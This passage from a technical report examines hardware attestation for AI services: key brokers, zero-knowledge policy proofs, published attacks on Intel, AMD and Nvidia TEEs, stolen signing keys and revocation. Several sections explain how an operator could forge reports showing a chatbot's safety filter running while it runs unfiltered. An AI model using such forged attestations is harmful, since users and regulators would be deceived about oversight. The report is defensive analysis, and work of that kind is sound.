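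An attacker may not need the root secret. Someone who wants one application's keys can forge an attestation for that application, and the service will release them, as a key broker would. Since the application has the same keys on every kind of machine, they are only as safe as the weakest chip the service accepts. Breaking either the chip or the service is enough to get the keys, however many nodes share the root secret. The service's main advantage is that, once someone discovers the theft, it can exclude the compromised chip and replace the keys.

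Excluding a flawed chip line can also leave too few nodes to use the secret. If four of the nine nodes run on that line, removing them leaves five, and six are needed. Applications could not then get their keys after a restart, and might lose access to their stored data. The group therefore needs nodes on several makers' chips before a flaw appears, and a way to transfer shares to new nodes quickly.

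The smart contract's rules are another risk. Whoever can change the list of approved programs can approve one that copies an application's keys, and honest nodes will admit it. The people in charge may also act too slowly, letting a thief keep using a broken chip, or act on a false alarm and cut off innocent customers. The blockchain lets outsiders see such decisions, though not necessarily in time to stop them.

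Users can see whether an application depends on this arrangement. Phala's documentation for Google's Intel machines lists the link to the key service among the values the processor measures. Anyone relying on an application that uses this arrangement should examine who runs the nodes and who controls the contract as carefully as they would examine Intel or Amazon.

### A proof in place of a signature

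The approaches described so far require the user to trust a signer. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should instead attach a proof to each important action, showing that the action complies with an agreed policy. The recipient checks the proof and doesn't have to trust the agent, its operator or any chip.

The policy first has to become arithmetic. Gabbay's method turns each condition into an expression that equals zero if the condition is true and is positive if it's false:

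- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)².
- "Both conditions hold" becomes the sum of their expressions, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are.
- "At least one condition holds" becomes the product of their expressions, because a product is zero if any factor is.

Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the payment *p* equals the invoice total *t* and the recipient *r* is supplier 17 or supplier 42. The policy becomes

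(*p* − *t*)² + (*r* − 17)² × (*r* − 42)²

If the agent pays $500 to supplier 42 for a $500 invoice, the result is 0 + 625 × 0 = 0, so the payment complies. If it pays $510 instead, the result is 100, and no valid proof should exist.

For a calculation with many steps, the agent supplies a table in which each row points to the earlier row it builds on. To show that 2² = 4, the table also needs rows for 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2. If the table contains only the final row, the check fails even though the answer is right. The policy's expression covers every row, so it tests that the working is valid as well as that the result is correct.

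Proof systems encode the table as polynomials and test them at random points, so the recipient doesn't have to read the whole table. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less agree at no more than a million points. If the recipient picks a point at random from 10³⁸ possibilities, a false claim has at most a one in 10³² chance of passing. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the private data, so the agent could prove it followed the payment policy without revealing the invoice.

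Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference apply the same idea to the AI model. A developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, then proves that those weights and a given input produce a certain output. The finance chatbot's developer could use such a proof to show, without a TEE, that the filter model had examined a reply and passed it.

Proofs are difficult to produce for language models because the models do so much arithmetic. A language model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A filter model with 8 billion parameters that reads a 500-token reply therefore does about 4 trillion multiplications, and the proof has to account for all of them. Producing a proof generally takes far more computation than the original calculation. By contrast, the enclave in Proof-of-Guardrail produces its attestation in about a tenth of a second, and signing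 takes no longer for a larger program. Gabbay leaves measuring the overhead of proving to future work, along with much of the engineering needed for a usable system.

Proofs are therefore more promising for small, exact rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools, than for a filter that is a large model. The developer would prove that the final action obeyed the rule and leave the model's reasoning out of the proof.

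Even a perfect proof requires some trust. It shows that an action satisfied the written policy, but the policy may not be sensible, and the program that translates it into arithmetic might contain a bug. The agent could also invent an invoice, and the proof would still show that the payment matched it. In some proof systems, the people who set up the parameters briefly hold secret numbers, and anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Those numbers are a root of trust too, though Halo2, one of the systems Gabbay suggests, doesn't need them.

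A user checking a proof of inference must also know which model the weights belong to. The proof refers to a hash, and only the publisher's signature or similar evidence connects that hash to a name such as Llama Guard 3. Proof systems work most easily with whole numbers, so the developer may have to round the weights first, which raises the same difficulty that Liu and Tsai found with quantized copies.

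Developers can also use proofs alongside hardware keys. A virtual TPM's certificate often reveals which region a server is in, and a company might prefer to keep that private. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof that the server belongs to one of several approved cloud operators, without revealing which one. They expect the main obstacle to be persuading the operators to publish the necessary lists.

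Proofs are a weaker substitute for a TEE when the user wants privacy. Zero-knowledge proofs hide data from the person who checks the proof, but the computer that produces the proof normally needs access to all of it. A user could verify that the filter had checked a reply about their savings, and the developer could still read the whole conversation.

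## Can hardware keys be kept secret from whoever runs the machine?

A hardware key protects the finance chatbot's user only if the people who run the server can't use it to certify something false. They could extract the key and sign whatever they like on another computer, or leave it in the chip and get the chip to sign a false measurement. In 2025 and 2026, researchers carried out both attacks on Intel's server processors and on AMD's.

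### Reading Intel's keys from memory

An Intel processor keeps its attestation keys in main memory while it uses them. The processor encrypts everything it stores there, but the data travels along exposed wires to separate memory modules that plug into the circuit board. Anyone who can open the server can insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and observe the encrypted data.

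On Intel's and AMD's servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted text. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still notice repeats, work out which encrypted text stands for which value, and recognise those values when a program signs something. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier design for PCs, which didn't encrypt deterministically but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

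A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University exploited the weakness in autumn 2025 with an attack called WireTap. They attacked SGX, an Intel TEE that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines, on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Intel acknowledged the attack but said it was outside SGX's threat model, the list of attackers the product is designed to resist.

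In October, researchers from the same two universities published TEE.fail, which extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, on the kind of equipment that earlier work had priced at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The team demonstrated the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6.

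Researchers extracted the key that an Intel chip uses to certify the machine's other attestation keys. With it, they could create new attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on an unprotected computer. Their test machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel listed its status as "UpToDate", so a careful verifier would have had no reason to reject the reports.

AMD fared somewhat better against TEE.fail, which did not extract its attestation key. That key stays inside the Secure Processor instead of main memory. TEE.fail did extract signing keys that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, was using inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 chips. AMD's newest defence against this kind of observation did not prevent the extraction, because it hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone monitoring the memory bus.

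Stealing such a key could harm a chatbot's user almost as much as stealing the attestation key. An operator who stole the key for the attested connection could show the user the genuine report but answer from an unfiltered program on another machine.

Protecting the attestation key more carefully would not have kept Intel's customers safe either. On Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs, Chuang and colleagues took a node's private key directly from protected memory and used it to get the network's master key, without needing to forge an attestation.

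### Passing Nvidia's attestation without protection

Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads outside any TEE, without breaking an Nvidia chip. A GPU's report doesn't show which computer the GPU is plugged into, so the verifier relies on measured software in the processor's TEE to establish that.

Someone with an extracted Intel key can pass attestation without running the measured software. They obtain a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, then sign a false Intel report that a confidential virtual machine collected it. Both signatures are valid, but the workload runs on an ordinary GPU, where the operator can read the prompts, alter the replies or remove the safety filter.

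The team demonstrated this on two applications that use dstack, the software behind Phala's confidential cloud. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model.

Nvidia's own device key has a better record. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) intercepted the traffic between Nvidia's drivers and an H100 to reconstruct how the protection works. They report that only one security processor on the GPU can read the fused key. They do not report extracting it, and none of the other attacks in this section extracted it.

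Part of the explanation is that an H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. The data in that memory is unencrypted while the GPU works on it, but an attacker would have to open the package to reach the wires, and would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia doesn't promise protection against someone who succeeds.

The clean record is still weak evidence that the key is safe. Gu and colleagues complain that Nvidia publishes few specifications and keeps most of the relevant firmware closed, so outsiders have had less chance to find flaws. Attackers have also had little need to look for them, because breaking the processor is usually enough. Nvidia's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the processor, and that machine holds all the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU.

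### Forging a report without the key

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged Intel TDX reports without extracting any keys (*DDRop*). Their interposer costs $159 in parts when built in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. Someone has to visit the server once to install it, which takes minutes. After that, whoever controls the hypervisor and the BIOS can carry out the whole attack in software. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail's second-hand equipment required a slower setting that the server's customers might have noticed.

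DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't detect that it is old. Detecting this would require a guarantee called freshness, which Intel and AMD both left out of their server designs so that encryption could cover a large memory.

On TDX, the researchers used lost writes to gain access to the records that Intel's firmware keeps about each virtual machine. They started their own virtual machine, which could contain any program, and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's hardware then signed a report containing the false measurement. A developer could do the same with the finance chatbot by running it without its filter and substituting the measurement of the filtered version.

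The team also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which let them copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. Afterwards, they restored the original records so that the victim's attestation looked normal. This debug-mode attack works only under TDX's default setting, and a stronger optional setting prevents it but not the forged measurement. DDRop can interfere with AMD's virtual machines too, but the team forged reports only on Intel's.

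The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing. Fortanix, a confidential computing company, had already warned Intel in 2025 about similar attacks using interposers that replay old data, and Intel answered that its memory encryption does not protect against them.

### Attacks on AMD that need only software

Customers can guard against interposers by keeping strangers away from the server, but this doesn't protect them from the cloud operator's software. AMD designed SEV-SNP to provide that protection, yet two attacks published in 2026 used only software.

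Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors. Another team had obtained the same secret in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage, which normally requires opening the case. Shen and Qin needed no equipment beyond the server. They assume the attacker fully controls the host's software and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. A cloud operator can do both remotely.

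The attack has two stages. The first loads an old version of AMD's firmware and uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run the attacker's code on the Secure Processor. This alone would achieve little, because AMD's versioned keys give the old firmware an old key, and verifiers can reject reports signed with it.

Shen and Qin then defeated the versioned keys. The chip blocks reads of the seed once the start-up code has used it, but they found that it does not block writes to the fuses that hold the seed. They exploited this in two independent ways. In the first, they made the chip accept their own firmware under the highest possible version number, 255. Firmware with that number receives enough information to compute the keys for all other versions. In the second, they deduced the seed one bit at a time by changing fuses and observing whether the chip's key changed. Either method lets an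 attacker forge reports for any firmware version.

AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. This is a poor answer because the flaw is in the chip's permanent start-up code, which AMD can't change, so an attacker can always go back to the old firmware. In 2021 AMD tried to fix the problem by raising the version number of the fixed firmware, but write access to the fuses makes version numbers useless. Newer generations of EPYC have an extra check that stops the first stage of the attack, and Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan.

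The second software attack, from a team at ETH Zurich, works on a current chip. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how, while the server starts up, a malicious host can redirect the Secure Processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but part of the table that protects the virtual machines' memory is never filled in. The hypervisor can then read and change that memory or obtain valid attestation reports with false contents.

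According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, and the server must contain a device such as a graphics card, as any AI server does. The researchers tested one EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip, and gained access to a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the Secure Processor signed it. They did not extract a key. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable but had none they could test.

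AMD treated Mior as a real defect. It lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August, and it planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in December. Customers have to wait for their server maker to release the platform firmware.

### Which flaws an update can fix

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Tested on | Result | Can an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access, under $1,000, control of the software | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Extracts the attestation key | No |
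| TEE.fail | Physical access, under $1,000, control of the software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Extracts Intel's key; on AMD, extracts keys from inside the virtual machine | No |
| DDRop | One brief visit, $159 in parts, control of the software | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Forges reports on TDX; no key extracted | Unlikely, because the hardware lacks freshness |
| Milan extraction | Control of the software and stored firmware | AMD EPYC 7413 | Extracts the root seed | No |
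| Mior | Control of the software and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | AMD EPYC 9135 | Forges reports; no key extracted | Yes |

Flaws like Mior are common and manageable. The same group at ETH Zurich had already published a similar attack, described in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), that forged AMD's reports. AMD released firmware against it in late 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware number that verifiers should require in a report, such as 5 for an EPYC 9005 chip and 29 for an EPYC 7003 chip. Intel has such flaws too. In an August 2026 advisory, Intel (2026) announced firmware updates for high-severity problems in the TDX module, some of which might let privileged software gain further powers.

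This repair works only while the chip's secrets remain secret. Anyone who has extracted the root seed from a Milan (EPYC 7003 series) chip can sign a report showing number 29 regardless of which firmware the machine is running, so the verifier's check no longer proves anything about that chip.

The flaws that the memory attacks exploit are harder to fix because the encryption circuits are part of the silicon. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it can't change the encryption on current processors with a microcode update, and they expect interposers to work for the foreseeable future. According to SecurityWeek, the inventors of Battering RAM, another interposer attack from 2025, confirmed that neither software nor firmware can patch it. A server bought today will probably have this weakness until it's scrapped.

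Amir reported in November 2026, in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, that AMD is building physical protection into the back of the silicon in some products, apparently its Versal chips rather than its EPYC server processors. Even on a server processor, a shield on the chip wouldn't stop someone from tapping the wires that lead to the memory.

### "Physical access is out of scope"

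Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel said the research "does not change" its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation and notes that AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP already excluded physical attacks.

There is a reasonable case for treating physical attacks as out of scope. No chip can resist every attack by somebody with unlimited time in a laboratory, and full freshness checks on a terabyte of memory would make the machine slower and more expensive than most customers want. AMD also doesn't apply the rule rigidly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another physical attack, reported by Muyan Shen. AMD called it out of scope but still released fixes for three generations of EPYC.

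Critics answer that the exclusion removes much of what customers thought they were buying. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says a TEE is meant to separate who runs a chip from who secures it, and whoever runs a chip usually has physical access to it. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Moore, a security specialist with three decades' experience, says physical access is "the entire point". The article finds that chip makers don't display the exclusion prominently, while they and their customers promote TEEs for servers in remote places where physical access is a leading threat.

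Experts differ on which physical attacks to rule out. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker may have physical access to the host and may even unplug the GPU, and they exclude only sophisticated attacks such as opening a chip's package. It is hard to call using DDRop sophisticated, since the board costs $159 and a technician can install it in minutes.

The exclusion does much less harm to uses of AI attestation where the people with physical access to the machine would not gain from a false report.

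A developer who rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud has the motive to fake the filter but can't get into the building. In that case, the chip makers' reply is good enough for most purposes, provided the user can confirm that the machine is in that cloud. It is also good enough for a company protecting its own data from hackers who break in over the internet. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who might still get access, including rogue technicians, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, and authorities who compel the operator to cooperate. These people are a serious worry for someone with state secrets, but few of them would want to fake a finance chatbot's filter.

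The reply fails when an AI company runs its models on its own servers and uses attestation to convince a regulator. The company under investigation has a motive to extract the keys, physical access to the machine and as much time as it likes. KNOX, the regulatory sandbox, excludes physical attacks from its threat model, so a regulator should not rely on evidence KNOX produces on servers the regulated company owns.

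It also fails for the developer who ships encrypted weights to a customer's own data centre. A customer who extracts one attestation key can get the key broker to release the decryption key, and needs to do this only once to keep a copy of the weights forever. The second-hand equipment costs $1,000, which is very little if the model cost millions of dollars to train.

Networks that let anybody join with an attested machine are the most vulnerable to key theft by an operator, who may be a stranger with a server at home, where nobody guards the building. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem that uses TDX and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of other users without being detected.

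### Why one leaked key matters so widely

A user can be deceived even if nobody has attacked the server that runs their chatbot. A verifier usually checks that a report comes from a genuine Intel or AMD chip with current firmware, and that the measurement is the expected one, but not which chip signed it. A key extracted from any genuine chip therefore works, and whoever holds it can sign any measurement. The dishonest developer can buy a used server, extract its key at home, and sign reports stating that the filter is running.

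The security of such a system depends on every chip the verifier would accept. Suppose each of *N* chips has an independent chance *q* of losing its key during a year. The chance that all of them keep their keys is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With *q* at one in a million, a single chip looks extremely safe. But if the verifier accepts a million chips, the result is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. The numbers here are only illustrations:

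| Chips the verifier accepts | Chance of a leak, *q* = 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of a leak, *q* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

The formula understates the verifier's risk because it treats leaks as random accidents, but an attacker can choose a chip to buy and work on it until the key comes out. If the attacker can repeat TEE.fail, *q* is close to 1 for that chip, and it hardly matters how well everyone else guards their machines.

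DDRop and Mior do damage similar to a key leak without exposing the key. An attacker with one vulnerable machine can make it sign a false measurement, then present the report as evidence about a chatbot running elsewhere. The attacker must keep that machine available to sign new reports, which wouldn't be necessary with an extracted key.

### Accepting only listed machines

A verifier can reduce the problem by accepting reports only from specific chips it knows are in safe places. Chuang and colleagues suggest this defence. Google's registry and Intel's ownership endorsements apply it to Intel's processors, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a version that works across chip makers.

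In Sakurai's design, the organisation that looks after a group of servers collects each processor's permanent identifier and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report, or in the chip maker's certificate for the signing key, with the one in the organisation's certificate. It rejects the machine if they differ.

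As with Google's registry, a key stolen from an unlisted server fails this test, because the chip maker has certified the key for one particular chip and the thief can't change that certificate without the chip maker's signing key. The borrowed GPU report from TEE.fail also becomes useless, because the attacker no longer has an acceptable processor report to tie it to.

In the calculation, a list of 1,000 servers reduces the chance of a leak from 63% to 0.1% even if *q* stays the same. The list should also lower *q*, because an attacker can no longer pick a machine they own and must reach one that somebody is guarding.

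Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds for the extra check on both TDX and SGX, compared with the 300 milliseconds DCEA needs for a virtual TPM's signature. The organisation can also remove a machine itself, on the day it sells the server or suspects an attack, without waiting for Intel or AMD. The prototype also covers Arm's confidential computing, but Sakurai tested that part on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

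AMD may weaken this defence by giving cloud companies signing keys that don't come from a secret in a single chip. Shen and Qin explain that a chip's own key protects the company's key while AMD delivers it. Someone who extracted the root seed from one of a company's Milan servers might therefore obtain a signing key that verifiers accept for the company's other servers.

A list does not protect against an attacker who gets physical access to a listed machine, such as an insider with an interposer. Sakurai excludes that case from its threat model and makes the organisation responsible for securing its buildings and suppliers.

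A list of servers also doesn't help if the attacker writes it. For example, a dishonest AI company could list its own servers and use them to attest to its own model.

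## Which roots can be replaced after a stolen key or a broken algorithm?

Keeping a list of approved servers reduces the number of keys that could harm a verifier if leaked, but a key on the list may still leak. Supporters of software signing and vendor keys argue that an organisation can replace its own signing key in days, whereas a secret fused into a chip lasts as long as the chip. Real thefts only partly support this argument. Organisations have replaced some stolen keys quickly once they knew about the theft, but they were slow to find out, and some of their keys turned out to be as permanent as a fused secret.

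### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials who dealt with China. When someone logs in to Microsoft's web mail, Microsoft issues a signed token, and the mail servers admit whoever presents it. The key let the group sign its own tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US inquiry, the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

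State Department staff noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. They saw odd activity in their mail system on 15 June, and an alarm they had written went off the next day. By then the group had been inside some mailboxes for at least a month. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft first suspected ordinary causes such as stolen passwords, and took ten more days to discover that the tokens carried valid signatures from its own key. It replaced the key within days of that discovery.

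Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures in Government Email* reports that the company used to change these keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft could therefore have replaced the key, but it stayed in use for two years after its planned retirement.

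Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally attributed the theft to a software crash in April 2021. In that account, a snapshot of the crashed program contained the key, staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, and the group reached it through an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft added that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It still thinks an operational error let the key out, but it has no logs showing the theft.

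The stolen key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second mistake let it open government mailboxes too. Microsoft's software library checked that a signature was valid but not whether the key had authority over the account, and the mail system's developers assumed that the library checked both. A program that verifies attestations could have the same flaw if it accepts any key whose certificate chain ends at the right company.

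### Firmware keys that nobody could take back

Other companies have lost keys that sign firmware, the software that starts a computer. Many PCs have Secure Boot, which blocks any operating system without an approved signature from starting. Whoever holds the Platform Key, Secure Boot's master key, controls the list of approved signers.

*PKfail* (2024), a report by the firmware security company Binarly, describes how hundreds of device models shipped with Platform Keys that firmware suppliers had generated and shared among several device makers. One key, from the supplier AMI, had "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. Its private half was in a public code repository, in a file with a four-character password. According to Schneier, in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, hardly anyone noticed until January 2023, when Binarly came across it during another investigation.

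Binarly made the problem public in July 2024. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) report in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the share of affected firmware then fell sharply from about 10%, and that by May 2025 they had found no affected device among that year's releases. Computers already sold stay vulnerable until their owners install new firmware or a new key.

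In April 2023 a ransomware gang attacked the computer maker MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of its files. The files included 27 keys for signing firmware images and four private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that makes the processor check the firmware's signature before running it. To set up Boot Guard, the device maker burns into the hardware a hash that identifies its signing key. MSI could generate new private keys in seconds, but the computers it had sold would continue to accept the old ones. The leaked Boot Guard keys affected 116 MSI devices. Matrosov and Pagani found that some firmware released in 2025 still relied on leaked Boot Guard keys.

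In another leak that year, a firmware update for Clevo devices contained two Boot Guard private keys, and some of the files stored them unencrypted. Matrosov and Pagani found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte computers that depended on those keys.

| Lost key | Cause | Detection | What a thief could forge | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Unknown | By a customer, at least a month after the misuse began | Login tokens for almost any Exchange Online account | Days, once Microsoft identified the key |
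| AMI test key (PKfail) | Makers shipped a test key, and its private half leaked | Public warning about 18 months after Binarly found the leak | Approval of start-up software | Quick for new models; up to the owner for old ones |
| MSI, 2023 | Ransomware attack | The gang released the files | Firmware for 116 devices | None for the fused keys |
| Clevo, 2025 | Keys left in an update | An outsider told Binarly | Firmware for some Gigabyte devices | None for the fused keys |

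MSI's Boot Guard keys were ordinary software signing keys, which the company held and used to sign code. They were permanent because the machines that check the signatures cannot be given a new public key. Whether a root can be replaced therefore depends more on whether verifiers can be updated than on where the private key is. The finance chatbot's user checks Amazon's signature with an app. If Amazon lost its root key, it could publish a new root certificate and the app's developer could update the app.

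Using more keys limits the damage from each theft. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2024 and six in Acer's. A thief who steals one of Lenovo's keys can attack fewer machines, but Lenovo has many more keys to guard and track.

### How a chip maker recovers from a flaw

Chip makers can also replace keys, provided the secret underneath them is safe. They call the process TCB recovery. On AMD's server processors it has four steps:

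1. AMD corrects the firmware and gives it a higher security version number.
2. Server makers package the firmware, and the operator writes it to the motherboard and restarts the machine. For some fixes, the operator can load new SEV firmware or microcode without a restart.
3. The chip derives a new attestation key from its root seed and the new version number, and AMD certifies that key on request.
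4. Verifiers raise the minimum version they accept, so they reject anything signed with the old key.

This can take months, as with AMD's fix for Mior. A verifier who raises the minimum early will reject honest machines still waiting for the update, while one who raises it late will keep trusting vulnerable machines. Verifiers tend to raise it late. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable Intel machines still passed attestation as trusted in 2022, months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

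TCB recovery stops working when an attacker knows the root seed, which Shen and Qin extracted from Milan processors. The attacker can compute the key for any new version, and AMD will certify that key because it is the correct one for that chip.

Shen and Qin suggest that future chips could derive the attestation key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number. Altered firmware would then get the wrong key, whatever its version number. But AMD could no longer release two different builds under one number, and new firmware couldn't derive the keys of older versions. The change would make the seed harder to steal, but it wouldn't help after a theft, because the attacker could use the stolen seed and AMD's official firmware to calculate the same key.

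Intel has had a comparable loss. According to Unmitigated Risk, in March 2026 a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root key for SGX from Gemini Lake, a line of low-power PC chips. The key is in the chip's fuses, so Intel can't change it with a patch.

### What remains after a root secret leaks

The least disruptive response to a stolen key is to stop trusting the one machine it came from. The chip maker can revoke the chip's certificate, or the organisation that lists approved servers can remove that server, and only the customers on it have to move. But this requires knowing which chip's key was stolen, and a developer who has extracted a key from a used server at home has no reason to report it. A careful verifier might notice one chip's identifier appearing in more conversations than a single machine could handle.

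Revoking one key may also affect more than one machine. If a cloud company revokes an AMD signing key that is not tied to a single chip, every server that signs with it needs a new key.

The owner of an Intel server whose key has leaked can reset its platform identity, then get new certificates and endorsements. This is worth doing if the attacker has permanently lost access to the memory slots, since otherwise they can extract the new key in the same way. AMD's root seed is fused into the chip, so attestations from a Milan chip whose seed has leaked can never be trusted again.

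The last resort is to reject the whole product line. This makes sense for Milan, because every Milan chip has the same flaw in its permanent start-up code. Rejection mostly hurts people who did nothing wrong. Their servers still run, but they can't prove to a verifier what the servers are running, and owners of the hardware must buy newer machines. Applications that took their keys from the rejected chips can also lose their data, as Phala warns. AMD decided that Shen and Qin's attack needs no action, so it hasn't asked anyone to reject Milan, and each verifier has to decide alone.

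### Getting the news to verifiers

Programs that check signatures will keep accepting a stolen key until they receive its revocation. In Sello, the receipt system described in *Notarized Agents*, an agent's owner keeps a copy of the list of valid service keys and refreshes it at least every 24 hours. Some owners will therefore still accept a stolen key for up to a day after it is revoked.

Revocation is far slower in PC firmware. Secure Boot keeps a list of programs it must not start, and Matrosov and Pagani found that the official copy on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body for PC firmware, lacked entries that were in Microsoft's official copy. Manufacturers who used the Forum's copy left their customers open to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

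Some keys are too widely used to revoke, even though replacing them may be technically easy. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani found a flawed start-up program with a valid Microsoft signature. Most PCs trust the key behind that signature, which Microsoft also uses to sign the program that lets Linux start under Secure Boot. Revoking the key would stop many Linux machines from starting, so the practical remedy is to block only the flawed program.

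### Reports signed before the theft

Revocation matters to anyone who keeps reports as evidence, though hardly to a chatbot user who checked a report last month and has already acted on the advice. Suppose a regulator has stored a year of the finance chatbot's attestation reports, and in June the chip maker revokes the signing key because somebody stole it on 1 March. The reports from January are genuine, but the thief can now forge reports, backdate them to January and give them equally valid signatures.

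The regulator can't go by the date inside the report, which the thief controls, or by a nonce, which shows freshness only to the person who chose it and saw the answer arrive. Sello's rule for stolen keys, which uses the log's time, would also work for attestation reports if the developer logged a hash of each one on the day the chip signed it:

| Report | Logged | Decision, with revocation dated 1 March |
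|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from January | January | Accept |
| Forged in April, dated January | April | Reject |
| Genuine, from January | Never | Reject, since it looks the same as the forgery |
| Genuine, from April | April | Reject |

A log entry proves that a report existed by a certain time. The verifier can also show that the report is no older than its stated date by using a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as the log's latest root, as the nonce.

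As with Sello, the weak point is the period between the theft and the revocation date, because the date of the theft may be unknown. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft didn't know when its key was stolen. Microsoft first theorized that the theft happened after April 2021, but a strict reader would have to distrust everything signed since the company created the key in 2016. Milan chips have no safe date, because the flaw was present in the first chip sold. A report logged in 2022 is still better evidence than one logged after Shen and Qin published their method, because far fewer people could have forged it.

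None of this applies to a key that its owner retires on schedule. Sello keeps the old public key in its list so that owners can still check old receipts.

### When the algorithm fails

In all of these cases, someone had to get hold of a secret. But if an attacker can break the mathematics behind a signature scheme, they can calculate the private key from the public key, which appears in the certificate. Locked buildings, HSMs and fuses don't protect against this, and every key of that type is at risk at once.

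Most attestation depends on two old families of signature schemes, elliptic-curve schemes and RSA. AMD's chips sign reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, and the keys above theirs in AMD's certificate chain use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Intel's and Amazon's attestation reports also carry ECDSA signatures, and Sello's services sign with Ed25519, another elliptic-curve scheme. A large enough quantum computer would break all of these, so NIST has standardised replacements called post-quantum algorithms.

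On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect attestation keys.

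Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says he was briefed, has gone a little further. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, which would include all the attestation schemes just described. Prince did not say that either family is broken. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and will move their critical systems sooner.

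### Which parts of a chip's chain can change

A company can use software to replace the upper part of the chain. For example, AMD could create a post-quantum root key, publish its certificate and wait for verifiers to update.

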